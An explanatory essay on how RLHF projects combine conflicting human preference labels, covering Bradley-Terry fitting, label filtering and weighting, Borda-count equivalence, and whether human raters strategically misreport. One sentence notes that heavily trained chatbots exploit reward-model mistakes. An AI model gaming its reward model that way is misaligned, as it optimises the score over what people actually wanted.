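# Combining conflicting human preference labels, and whether raters misreport when they know the rule

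## Preference labels, why raters disagree, and what counts as misreporting

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. A rater (also called an "annotator" or "labeler") reads two outputs and picks the better one, and the developer trains the system to produce more of what raters pick. Developers collect judgements from many raters, who often disagree, so they need a procedure to combine the conflicting judgements into a single training signal, much as a voting rule turns ballots into a winner. Voters can sometimes get a result they prefer by casting a ballot that does not match their real opinion, and raters who know the procedure might do the same with their labels. Researchers have worked out mathematically when this would benefit a rater, but finding out whether raters actually do it requires a different kind of evidence.

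### From one label to a trained model

In one comparison from PRISM, a public collection of people's feedback on chatbots, the prompt asked who the South African president is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 answered Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and advised checking recent sources. The rater preferred GPT-4's response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of the statistics behind the method, uses this pair as its running example. In its simplest form, a preference label records which of two outputs the rater preferred for a prompt, but not why or by how much.

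The developer then fits a reward model to a large set of such labels. The reward model is usually a language model whose final layer the developer has replaced with a component that outputs a single numerical score for any response to any prompt. Finally, the developer trains the chatbot to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier version, because heavy training can otherwise lead it to exploit the reward model's mistakes. By this stage the reward model is scoring responses that no rater saw. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the labels, but the raters' role stays nearly the same, as Coyne argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026).

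To get from labels to scores, most projects use the Bradley-Terry model. It turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores one point more than B, the probability that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of two points gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same probability as scores of 105 and 104.

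Fitting uses the formula in reverse, to estimate scores from labels. Suppose a developer has 100 labels on one pair, 73 for A and 27 for B. Each label for A pushes the gap between the scores wider and each label for B pushes it narrower, and the push is stronger the less probable the label was under the current scores. At a gap of 1, each label for A pushes with strength 0.27 and each label for B with strength 0.73. The total push is about 20 in each direction (73 × 0.27 and 27 × 0.73), so the pushes cancel and fitting stops at a gap of 1.

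A hundred raters who each lean slightly towards A would produce a 73–27 split, and so would 73 raters who are certain of A and 27 who are certain of B. The fitted gap is 1 in both cases, so it does not distinguish between them.

### Why raters disagree

Some dissenting labels are mistakes, made when a rater skims, misreads a response or clicks the wrong button. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classifies such disagreement as noise, meaning unwanted variation that obscures the true label. Its recommendation to find and fix these mistakes assumes that a true label exists.

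Vague instructions produce disagreement that looks similar. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether labels measure preferences at all, gives the example of a project that asks which response is more helpful. One rater takes that to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. These raters may all be careful and consistent, in which case asking them the same question twice would not reveal the problem, because each would interpret it the same way both times.

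Raters also disagree because their tastes and values differ. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, took two datasets in which several raters had judged each pair, picked out the pairs on which raters had clearly split, and read examples to work out why. Length was the most common factor, present in 38% of the splits in one dataset and 44% in the other. For example, when a prompt asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift necklace, raters disagreed over whether they preferred a 356-word response or a 53-word one. Unclear prompts were a factor in about a fifth of the splits. Errors in the responses, which some raters miss or mind less than others, were a factor in 14% and 24% of the splits in the two datasets. Raters also split over whether and how a chatbot should refuse a risky request.

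These shares are rough because a split can have several causes, and three of the researchers agreed only moderately when they independently classified new examples. The causes are also limited to what a reader could infer from the texts. None of the ten categories covers a rater who knowingly chose the worse response, and reading the responses could hardly have revealed this.

The last source of disagreement is answers that raters make up on the spot. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that their answers change when they are asked again months later. Ghafouri and colleagues found the same thing in PRISM, where raters score individual responses as well as choosing between them. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In a second dataset,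 where raters score how harmful a request is, one person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it. The researchers classified 57% of the 44 repeat cases they examined in PRISM as answers with no preference behind them. They had selected those cases because the scores conflicted, so the figure does not estimate how common such answers are among all labels.

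### What averaging does to each kind

Averaging deals well with slips. Three raters who each independently pick the better response 80% of the time will produce a correct majority about 90% of the time. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model's fitted scores rank outputs in the same order as their average value to the raters if the random error in raters' judgements is independent from one output to the next and follows the same (reasonably ordinary) distribution for each.

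Made-up answers do not always meet that condition. In the harm dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent raters scored requests about 13 points lower on the 100-point scale than the more consistent ones, so including them shifts the average towards leniency. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The scale itself may explain part of the link between inconsistency and lower scores, since a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The paper leaves open whether removing the inconsistent raters gives a better reward model.

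When raters disagree because their values differ, averaging their labels favours one side. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps school students with college applications. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and would rather see something else. If, to use invented numbers, the information is worth −1 to the 80% of students who find it a nuisance and +20 to the other 20%, the average value of showing it is +3.2. But the labels don't record how much more the minority had at stake, and four in five go against showing the information, so the reward model learns to score it down.

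Pooling, which means training one reward model on everybody's labels without recording who gave which, can also produce scores that match no rater's preferences. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) describes two raters who label cups of coffee at various temperatures, one preferring iced and the other hot. If they supply equal numbers of labels on the same iced and hot cups, the labels split evenly and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the two cups the same score, which both raters would consider wrong.

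*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) says that using a single score assumes a shared human intuition that statistics can recover. Where raters' views conflict, the fitted score is in effect a collective decision that goes against some of them. Raters who expect to lose have a reason to try to influence the decision, unlike raters who differ only through errors that average out. Strategic labelling is therefore possible mostly where raters differ in values or tastes.

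A project often cannot tell from the labels alone why its raters disagreed. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of a hate-speech dataset with three raters per post, acknowledges that a two-to-one split might reflect a real difference over what counts as hate speech or one rater misreading the post.

### Sincere reports and strategic ones

A report is sincere if the label states the rater's own judgement on the question asked. That question varies because projects want different things from raters. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Raters may stand in for the system's designers and answer as they think the designers would. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what the community accepts. Or they may have some authority of their own, as a sample of the public that gets a say in how the system behaves. Suppose a rater finds a joke harmless but marks it offensive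 because they think most people would take offence. The label is sincere if the question was how most people would react, but false if it was what the rater personally thought. Coyne finds that published projects seldom state which role they intend, so some apparent misreports will come from raters who answered a different question from the one the designers meant.

A strategic misreport is a label that departs from the rater's own judgement in order to change the result or the rater's pay. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical definition of misreporting to change the result. Each rater has a private scoring function, and a truthful rater labels according to the Bradley-Terry formula applied to it. A truthful rater who privately scores A one point above B therefore still picks B 27% of the time. A rater misreports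 by labelling according to some other scoring function, chosen because the system trained on those labels scores higher on the private one. The definition covers a rater's whole pattern of labelling, because one based on single labels flipped after the fact would also count raters who were only correcting a slip.

A rater can exaggerate by picking their preferred response more often than they would if they labelled honestly. Suppose two raters give equal numbers of labels on one pair, and the first leans towards A by a gap of 1 while the second leans towards B by the same amount. If both label truthfully, the labels split evenly and the fitted gap is 0. If the first rater instead always picks A, about 63% of the pooled labels favour A and the fitted gap rises to 0.55. This kind of misreport is hard to catch by inspecting labels one at a time, because the rater might have given any one of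 them honestly and only the frequency is false.

A rule is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever labels the others submit. A rater gains if the system trained on their misreport is worth more to them, on average, than the system trained on their truthful labels. Kleine Buening and colleagues also use a looser standard, ε-strategyproofness, under which a rater can gain at most a small amount ε by misreporting.

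Strategic misreporting differs from both carelessness and hostile corruption. A careless rater has no result in mind. Hostile corruption is closer to strategic misreporting, and a separate line of research studies how much of it a training method can withstand. In that research, an attacker controls some fraction of the data, which in some versions includes the outputs under comparison as well as the labels. A strategic rater controls only his or her own labels and wants a system that is better by his or her own standards. Strategic labels also depend on the rule for combining them, so a strategic rater has reason to label differently when the rule changes, while a careless rater goes on as before. I'd be wary of drawing too sharp a line between strategic raters and attackers, however.

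If raters believe a falsehood and choose their labels to make a chatbot repeat it, their behavior fits the strategic definition of misreporting, and most developers would call it an attack.

### What a rater needs in order to steer the result

Steering a result by misreporting takes three things: a stake in the result, knowledge of the rule, and enough influence to change it.

Some raters have much more at stake than others. A contractor who compares two bean recipes for a model they will never use has little reason to care which wins. The students in the college example will use the chatbot whose behaviour they are voting on, and a rater with strong political views may care how a chatbot treats politics even if they don't use it. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that raters care about how the final system behaves, and give the example of a rater who misreports to reinforce narratives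 they favour.

Raters have a harder time learning the rule than voters in an election do, because the rule is part of a training formula. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that developers often have not deliberately chosen a voting rule, but the formula implements one anyway. A rater who knows the rule must also recognise when misreporting would help. If the rule is not strategyproof, there is at least one situation in which a rater can benefit from misreporting, but recognising it usually requires some idea of how the others will label.

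A single rater has less influence in a larger pool. In the exaggeration example, one rater out of two moved the gap by 0.55. The same exaggeration would move it by about 0.11 in a pool of ten whose labels would otherwise split evenly, and by about 0.001 in a pool of a thousand. These figures assume the simplest case, in which all raters supply the same number of labels and there is only one pair to compare. A rater who supplies far more labels than others, or a group that acts together, has more influence than these figures suggest.

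Raters have a second motive to misreport, even if they don't care about the AI system, because they want to keep their pay or their job. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a platform's contracting process selects who labels. Projects also check the people they hire. Coyne describes the two usual checks, agreement with "gold" labels that the designers wrote and agreement with other raters. Coyne also lists, among the designers' decisions, whether to remove raters who give too many unexpected answers. A rater who thinks B is better but expects A to match the gold label or the other raters' answers has a reason to write A. The rater needs some knowledge of the check and a guess about what others will answer, but no influence over the trained model.

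Raters who want to steer the result tend to exaggerate disagreement, while those who want to pass a check tend to hide it. Hiding disagreement is harder to notice, because it raises the agreement figures that projects treat as a sign of quality. Where designers only want raters to reproduce the designers' own judgement, a rater who guesses the expected answer is doing the job and has not misreported.

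### Proof that it pays, and evidence that people do it

Several of the works above prove that raters can gain by misreporting. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that pooled training ranks outputs by Borda count. Voting theorists already knew that voters can gain by misreporting under this rule. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that existing RLHF methods designed for raters with differing preferences are not strategyproof. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that the result of pooled training shifts continuously with the intensity of the preferences that raters report, which generalizes the exaggeration example. All of these proofs model the rater as a scoring function and leave out boredom, conscience and deadlines.

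An and Du go a step further when they write that annotators "are strategic agents once they understand the aggregation rule". They cite a theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues, which establishes an incentive to misreport but includes no observations of anyone acting on it. Such a proof also doesn't show that RLHF is unusually exposed to manipulation. An and Du themselves mention the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s, which establishes that when three or more options could each win, every voting rule that involves no chance and doesn't let a single voter always decide the outcome is open to manipulation. Nearly every election meets these conditions, including those in which almost everyone votes sincerely.

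Researchers studying misreporting have to observe how people label and also need a separate record of what those people really thought, because a false label looks the same as an honest one. Ordinary labelling projects don't keep such a record.

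## How labelling projects combine conflicting labels

Many labelling projects publish how they turn labels into training data, and their methods can produce opposite verdicts from the same labels. Suppose five raters compare a short response, A, and a long one, B, to the gold-or-silver necklace question on a scale from −3 ("A is much better") to +3 ("B is much better"). Three raters slightly prefer the long response and answer +1. The other two strongly prefer the short one and answer −3. The raters are imaginary, but the scale comes from *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset of over 40,000 comparisons that the chip company NVIDIA released for training reward models.

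### One rater per pair

The cheapest method is to ask a single rater about each pair. Suppose three of five raters prefer B and two prefer A. If the project picks one of them at random, it will record a preference for B with 60% probability and for A with 40%, and nobody will notice a conflict. The disagreement shows up only when the developer pools labels on many similar pairs and fits one set of scores to all of them.

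Some projects use one rater because nobody else can judge the responses. In PRISM and a similar dataset, Community Alignment, the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses (*What do Reward Models Memorize?*, 2026). In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of responses to questions from their own ChatGPT history. A model wrote one response in each pair with access to stored facts about the person and the other without.

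Other projects collect one label per comparison to save money. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early OpenAI project, taking the most common of three labels raised the raters' agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the researchers still usually collected one label so they could cover more comparisons. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had about 40 contractors rank four to nine responses at a time. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the researchers split each ranking into pairs (six for a ranking of four, 36 for a ranking of nine) and trained one reward model on all of them.

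Researchers still treat one label per comparison as normal. *ResponseRank* (2025) started from MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons with four labels each, and kept one randomly chosen label per comparison to imitate typical RLHF data.

### Counting votes and averaging scores

A majority vote of all five necklace raters picks B, three to two. If a project draws three of the five at random and takes their majority vote, B wins seven times in ten, because A wins only when both of its supporters are drawn. Averaging the five scores gives −0.6, a win for A, because the two raters who prefer A do so more strongly than the three who prefer B.

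Majority votes need a rule for ties, and the choice of rule can change the results considerably. MultiPref's official label is the majority vote of four raters, two crowd workers and two experts with a graduate degree in a relevant field. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that the two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of the pairs. The crowd workers and the experts picked opposite winners on 2.5% of pairs if a split within a group counts as a tie, and on 29.8% if it counts as a win for response A. On the 2,885 pairs where each group agreed internally, so no tie-break was needed, the groups picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

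Jha also ranked the six AI models that had written the responses, and the ranking was the same whichever group's labels were used. Jha estimates that a ranking of twenty models would almost certainly change depending on the group. Jha suspects that a reward model would reflect the disagreement because it learns from individual labels, but did not test this.

A project can also keep the split in the votes. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) converts the votes on each pair into a percentage, with a tie counting as half a vote for each side, so the necklace pair enters training as 60% for B. Coyne argues that a single verdict makes sense when raters are estimating a fact, and a percentage makes sense when the project wants to know what a community thinks.

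In *Reward Lightning* (2026), a project on video generation, five professional annotators score each video from 1 to 3 for motion, match to the prompt and visual quality, and the video with the higher weighted score wins. For some comparisons, the researchers instead pick the winner by a rule, such as always preferring a real video to a synthetic one.

AI models now supply many of the labels being combined. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gave several models some human-labelled pairs as examples, had them label new pairs, and combined the answers within each model, then across models. One human label can therefore affect many machine labels, which gives the rater more influence than a single vote would.

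### Dropping outliers and contested pairs

Wang and colleagues collected three to five labels per pair for HelpSteer3-Preference. They removed any pair that a rater had marked as having no valid response. For each remaining pair, they kept the three labels closest to one another, dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points, and otherwise averaged them and rounded the result.

For the necklace pair, the project keeps the three +1 labels and discards both −3 labels, so the dataset records B as slightly better, with perfect agreement. If only three raters had labelled the pair and answered +1, +1 and −3, the project would have dropped it. In both cases, the training data doesn't show that some raters strongly disliked the long response.

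*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) built on NVIDIA's earlier *HelpSteer* dataset (2023), increasing the number of raters per response from one to three. The project added two more raters if the first three differed by more than two points on a five-point helpfulness scale. The researchers measured agreement with a version of Cohen's κ that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. κ is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. For helpfulness, it started at 0.465. The researchers raised it to 0.706 by clarifying the guidelines, adding reviews, keeping only the three closest labels and removing the labels of raters who often disagreed with others. Dropping the roughly 10% of samples that were still contested raised it to 0.791. In all, the project discarded about half of the labels it had collected. The researchers acknowledged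 that some of the disagreement could reflect "inherent subjectivity or individual preferences", and described their cut-off as a compromise.

Part of the rise in κ is automatic. When raters choose between two options, any five labels must include three that match, so keeping the three closest would produce perfect agreement even if all five raters chose at random. HelpSteer3-Preference reports a κ of 0.890, measured after this step. Zhang and colleagues got 0.389 for HelpSteer2 when they converted individual raters' scores into preferences between responses. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since subtracting one noisy score from another adds noise, but the higher ones are poor measures of how often two people looking at the same pair would agree.

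Other projects discard more of their data. For the test set of *MER 2026* (2026), a competition on recognising emotions in video, three raters compared two descriptions of each clip, and the organisers kept only the 380 of 1,000 clips on which the raters reached consensus.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early RLHF project, researchers and hired raters each picked the best of four outputs. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 online participants relabelled pairs from HH-RLHF, a widely used public dataset.

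| Source | Whose labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | Researchers with one another, best of four | about 60% (chance: 25%) |
| | Researchers with hired raters, best of four | 38% and 46% on two tasks |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Raters with one another | 72% (chance: 50%) |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Raters with one another | 72.6% |
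| Wu | New participants with the dataset's existing labels | 56.1% (chance: 50%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | MultiPref raters with one another | κ 0.268 |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | Raters with one another, before and after filtering | κ 0.465 and 0.791 |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer3-Preference | Raters with one another, after filtering | κ 0.890 |

### Adjudication and discussion

A project can send a contested item to someone else instead of dropping it. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two of the researchers re-judged up to 100 contested cases of whether an AI had made something up, working independently at first. If they couldn't then agree, the final label was the majority of their two labels, the original label and the labels of two AI models. This works well when there is a fact to find. On the necklace pair, an adjudicator could only add a sixth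 opinion about length, and that opinion would decide the label.

Raters can also discuss comparisons to resolve disagreements. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest, but about 95% of the time on those they had discussed. For *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), three annotators discussed their labels before finalising them, and the majority then decided. The paper warns that agreement measured after discussion does not show how reliable the raters are independently. If a rater gives way to avoid an argument, their label isn't their own judgement, and the final dataset won't show this.

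Before the main labelling in *Reward Lightning*, annotators rate a trial batch of 200 pairs, discuss their disagreements "to unify their subjective standards", and repeat this until their agreement stops changing.

### Merging rankings

OpenAssistant was a volunteer effort to build an open dataset for training chatbots. Volunteers ranked replies to the same message, and the project merged conflicting rankings with a variant of Tideman's method, a voting rule also known as ranked pairs (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023, *OpenAssistant Conversations*). Tideman's method compares every pair of options by counting how many voters prefer each one. It then sorts the resulting victories from strongest to weakest and accepts them in that order, skipping any that would contradict those already accepted. *LA-MARRVEL* (2025), a tool that ranks candidate genes for rare diseases, uses the same basic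 algorithm.

Suppose the necklace raters also see response C, which recommends platinum. Two of the long-answer raters rank the responses B, A, C and the third ranks them B, C, A. Both short-answer raters rank them A, C, B. A beats C by four votes to one, and B beats both A and C by three to two. These results don't conflict, so the merged ranking is B, A, C. B comes first, as it would in a simple majority vote, even though two raters put it last, and the ranking doesn't depend on how much they disliked it.

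Majority preferences can also form a cycle. If the third long-answer rater ranks the responses C, B, A instead, then A beats C, C beats B and B beats A. The method accepts A's four-to-one win over C. The other two wins are both three to two, and accepting either one rules out the other, so a tie-breaking rule determines whether A or B comes first.

### Weighting raters by how reliable they seem

HelpSteer2 removed raters who often disagreed with the others. A less drastic approach is to give their labels less weight. The standard method for this comes from the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene, who in 1979 published a way to estimate how often different clinicians make mistakes in recording the same patient's history. It assumes that each item has one true answer and that raters differ in how often they report it correctly. The true answers and the raters' error rates are both unknown,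 so the method alternates between them, estimating each from the other.

A simplified version of the model gives each rater a single accuracy figure, while the full model gives each rater separate error rates for each true answer. Suppose the five raters label ten pairs. Six pairs have a clearly better response, and each rater mislabels one of them, with no two raters mislabelling the same pair. On the other four, as on the necklace pair, three raters choose the long response and two choose the short one.

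1. Take the majority label on each pair as a provisional truth. On the four pairs about length, the provisional truth is the long response.
2. Score each rater against it. The long-answer raters match on nine pairs out of ten. The short-answer raters match on five, because they lose all four pairs about length on top of their one slip.
3. Turn each accuracy into a weight, the natural logarithm of accuracy divided by one minus accuracy. An accuracy of 90% gives a weight of 2.2 and an accuracy of 50% gives a weight of 0.
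4. Add up the weights behind each response and convert the difference into a probability with the same formula that the Bradley-Terry model uses for scores. On a pair about length, the long response has a total of 6.6 and the short one has 0, so the method is 99.9% sure that the long response is better.
5. Score the raters again, this time against these probabilities, and repeat until the numbers stop moving.

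The estimated accuracies settle at about 88% for the long-answer raters and 45% for the short-answer raters. An accuracy below 50% gives a negative weight, so a short-answer rater's vote for the short response counts as slight evidence for the long one. The method therefore turns a three-to-two split over taste into near-certainty that the long response is better. On the six pairs with a plainly better response, the short-answer raters did as well as the others, but the method penalised them on those pairs too.

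Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, apply similar reasoning to ordinary chatbot users, whom a company can't test with planted questions because the users write the prompts. They propose to show each user two responses from models of different strength. An attentive user should favour the stronger model at some known rate, say 70% of the time, while a user who clicks at random will favour it half the time. Their formula places everyone else on a line between those points:

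P(user picks the stronger model) = 1/2 + attentiveness × (0.7 − 1/2)

A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time therefore has an estimated attentiveness of 0.5. The calculation is iterative, like Dawid and Skene's. It starts with a guess about how attentiveness varies across users, uses each user's choices to estimate that user's attentiveness, revises the guess and repeats. The company then trains only on labels from users whose estimated attentiveness is above a threshold. Cai and Li report that this filtering improved the trained model in their experiments.

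In the version Cai and Li analyse and test, all users share the same 70%. Suppose the stronger model writes longer responses. A careful user who likes brevity might pick each model half the time, and the formula would give that user an attentiveness of zero. Attentiveness cannot go below zero, so a user who consistently prefers the weaker model gets the same score as one who clicks at random. Cai and Li suggest grouping users when their prompts differ in subject, which might also help here if the groups matched users' tastes.

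### Raters who disagree with themselves

Comparing raters with their own earlier answers is a fairer test, because someone with a steady minority view will pass it. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their first answers. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called a response "much better" and 59%, not far above chance, when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers then trained and tested their reward model only on the "much better" labels. That rule would discard all three votes for B in the necklace pair and keep both votes for A.

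Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency in two ways, on PRISM and on PluriHarms, the 100-rater harm dataset mentioned earlier. First, they compared the scores one person gave to items with nearly the same meaning. The scores were at least 15 points apart in 136 of 683 cases (20%) in PRISM and 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. A wider count of about 44,000 PRISM cases, in the paper's appendix, gives 55%. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of requests, and in four of them one request was worse than the other, so some of those gaps are justified. In the three pairs that asked for the same thing, the scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases.

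The second method divides how much a rater's scores vary within one theme, such as privacy or self-harm, by how much they vary across the same number of randomly selected requests. A ratio near 1 means that knowing the theme doesn't help predict the rater's scores, which the researchers interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences. That interpretation seems a little harsh, because a theme can include both mild and alarming requests, and a rater who distinguishes sharply between them will also get a high ratio.

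The finding that filtering changes majority verdicts is based on this second measure. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each request and recorded whether most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 requests, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. These counts are hard to reconcile with the 18.6% that the paper gives as its main result. Seventeen requests would be 18.6% of a set of only 91, while the two counts together would be about that share of a set of 150. If the percentage combines both counts, removing the less consistent half of the raters changed about 11% of verdicts.

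People can also fail to recognise their own choices. Four times each, Wu's participants picked a response and then saw the other one on the next page, labelled as their choice. They had to explain the choice, and in 91% of the 200 cases they gave no sign of noticing the switch. Raters for HelpSteer3-Preference must justify every label in a sentence or two, but Wu's result suggests that such a justification is weak evidence that the label was sincere. Unstable answers also make strategic ones harder to spot, because a rater who answers differently the second time may just have changed their mind.

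### What raters know about the rule

Little is public about what raters know of how their labels are combined. The HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3-Preference and OpenAssistant papers include their guidelines, which they describe as covering what the scales mean, how to judge a response and what to do in awkward cases. Their accounts of the guidelines don't mention telling raters how the project would combine their labels. InstructGPT's contractors had detailed instructions and a shared chat room for questions. Developers of the largest models have often disclosed less. Wang and colleagues noted in the HelpSteer2 paper that Meta revealed only that it had used more than a million comparisons for Llama 2.

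Raters may learn more from the companies that hire them. HelpSteer3-Preference used two such firms, whose raters used the scale differently. Scale AI's raters mostly rated one response "better" than the other, while labels from Translated, which covered languages other than English, clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgements, but also that Translated's raters may have had easier prompts.

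Instructions seem to affect what raters write. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), the researchers told raters to focus on the substance of responses. An AI model classified 90.1% of the written justifications as mentioning qualities such as helpfulness or correctness, and 5.9% as mentioning style. These figures don't measure whether the raters ignored style when choosing.

Raters are more likely to know that someone is checking their work than to know the rule for combining their labels. HelpSteer's raters took a training course that ended in a test on 35 responses, and at least two people reviewed each of their labels. *Reward Lightning* hides test pairs in 5% of the work and discards all the data from anyone who fails them.

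OpenAssistant's volunteers could find out the rule more easily than most raters, because the project published its code. They also had some stake in the rankings, since writers earned points on a public leaderboard when other volunteers ranked their replies highly. A small number of very active people contributed a large share of the data. To find troublemakers, the moderators used a second leaderboard, the "Trollboard", which added up the reports, negative labels and down-votes each person received. It would have caught a spammer more easily than a volunteer who ranked good replies low to help a favourite.

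## What a reward model learns from pooled comparisons, and the incentive this creates

Most projects eventually pool their labels and fit one set of Bradley-Terry scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that these scores rank outputs in the same order as a Borda count, a voting rule. Under a Borda count, voters can sometimes help a favourite win by misreporting how they rank two other candidates. In the same way, a rater can sometimes push one response to the top with false labels on pairs that don't include it.

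### Pooled training as a Borda count

An output's Borda count is the number of times raters prefer it to another output, summed over all raters and all other outputs. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, illustrate it with five people ranking three colours. Two rank them red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green.

If each person labels all three pairs, the project has 15 labels. Red collects seven wins (five over green, two over blue), blue collects six (three over each of the others) and green collects two (both over blue). Red comes first even though blue is the majority winner, beating red and green by three votes to two each. This happens because the blue-first raters all put red second, while the red-first raters put blue last.

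Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these labels gives red a score 0.31 above blue's, and blue a score 1.24 above green's.

| Comparison | Share of labels | Probability from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

Every probability in the right-hand column differs from the corresponding share of the labels, and the one for red over blue is on the wrong side of 50%. But each color's total is right. Red's two probabilities add up to 140%, as do its two shares of the labels. Blue's add up to 120% in both cases (42% and 78% for the probabilities, 60% and 60% for the shares), and green's add up to 40%.

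The totals match because fitting stops only when no small change to any score would improve the fit. For each output a, that condition is:

Sum over the other outputs c of [P(a preferred to c, from the scores) − share of labels favouring a over c] = 0

Mathematicians call this the first-order condition. When the labels on a single pair split 73 to 27, the pushes cancel at a gap of 1, so the fit stops there. With several pairs, the pushes on an output only have to cancel in total, across all of its comparisons. For the colours, they can't cancel pair by pair, because there are three percentages to match and only two gaps to match them with.

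The theorem follows from this condition. Give each output an imaginary comparison with itself, which it wins half the time in both the scores and the labels, so that every output faces the same list of opponents. The predicted total for an output with score s is then the sum, over the whole list, of 1 / (1 + e^−(s − opponent's score)). This is the same function of s for every output, and it rises with s, so an output that wins more comparisons than another must have the higher score. Developers often add a penalty on large scores, but the term this adds to the condition also rises with s, so the order stays the same.

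The proof assumes that the project has unlimited labels, that it compares every pair equally often with the same mix of raters, and that the reward model can give any output any score. Real projects meet none of these conditions fully. Many collect one label for each pair they compare, and the reward model has to generalise from those labels to pairs that nobody compared.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* relaxes the condition on pairs. If some outputs appear more often than others, the scores follow a Borda count that gives more weight to wins over the more frequent outputs. In the colour example, blue overtakes red if green appears less than half as often as each of the other two. A project can therefore change the winner by generating different responses, even if no rater changes a label.

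Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which one colour is removed. They generated 2,048 labels from the five rankings, trained a reward model on them, and used it to train Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, on a prompt that asks for a favourite colour. The trained model answered red nearly every time. When they left out green and kept everyone's ranking of red and blue, the same procedure produced a model that answered blue. The raters were simulated and always labelled sincerely, so the experiment tests how training counts the labels but not whether people would lie.

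### What the count leaves out

A Borda count ignores how much each win matters to the rater. In the college-grant example, the poorer students are a fifth of the total and value the Pell Grant information at +20, a made-up figure. The response that includes this information wins 20% of its comparisons with an ordinary response, and it would still win 20% if these students valued the information at +2,000 or +0.01.

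With more than two responses, the comparisons partly reflect how strongly raters feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that each rater's contribution to an output's Borda count is the share of all the outputs that the rater values less. Suppose the chatbot has ten possible responses, again with invented rankings. The poorer students put the grant response first, so among them it beats all nine others. If the richer students put it eighth, it wins about 38% of its comparisons overall and ends up in the lower half of the ranking. If they put it fifth, it wins about 64%. A minority can therefore raise the ranking of a response that the majority is lukewarm about, but once the minority puts it first, caring about it more makes no difference.

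Siththaranjan and colleagues don't see this as purely a defect, because giving full weight to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

A better training method could not, in general, recover the missing information from the same labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this by constructing two populations that no algorithm can tell apart. In both, output A is worth 0 to everyone. In the first, B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, an average of +1. In the second, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, an average of −1. Half of each population prefers B, so the labels from both split evenly, however many the developer collects. An algorithm that scores B above A is wrong about the second population, and one that doesn't is wrong about the first. The developer would need other evidence, such as ratings of how much each output is worth to people,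 and raters could exaggerate those too.

Pooled training can go wrong even when the majority and the average agree, which they don't in the grant example. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of people value output A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. For output B, 90% value it at 3 and the rest at 1, and everyone values output C at 2. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2. A majority agrees with this order on every pair, since A beats both B and C with 60% of the labels, and B beats C with 90%. But B has the highest Borda count because of its large margin over C. Expressed as an average win rate, B's count is 0.60 and A's is 0.57. C loses a majority vote to both A and B, yet including it determines their order, as including green does for red and blue.

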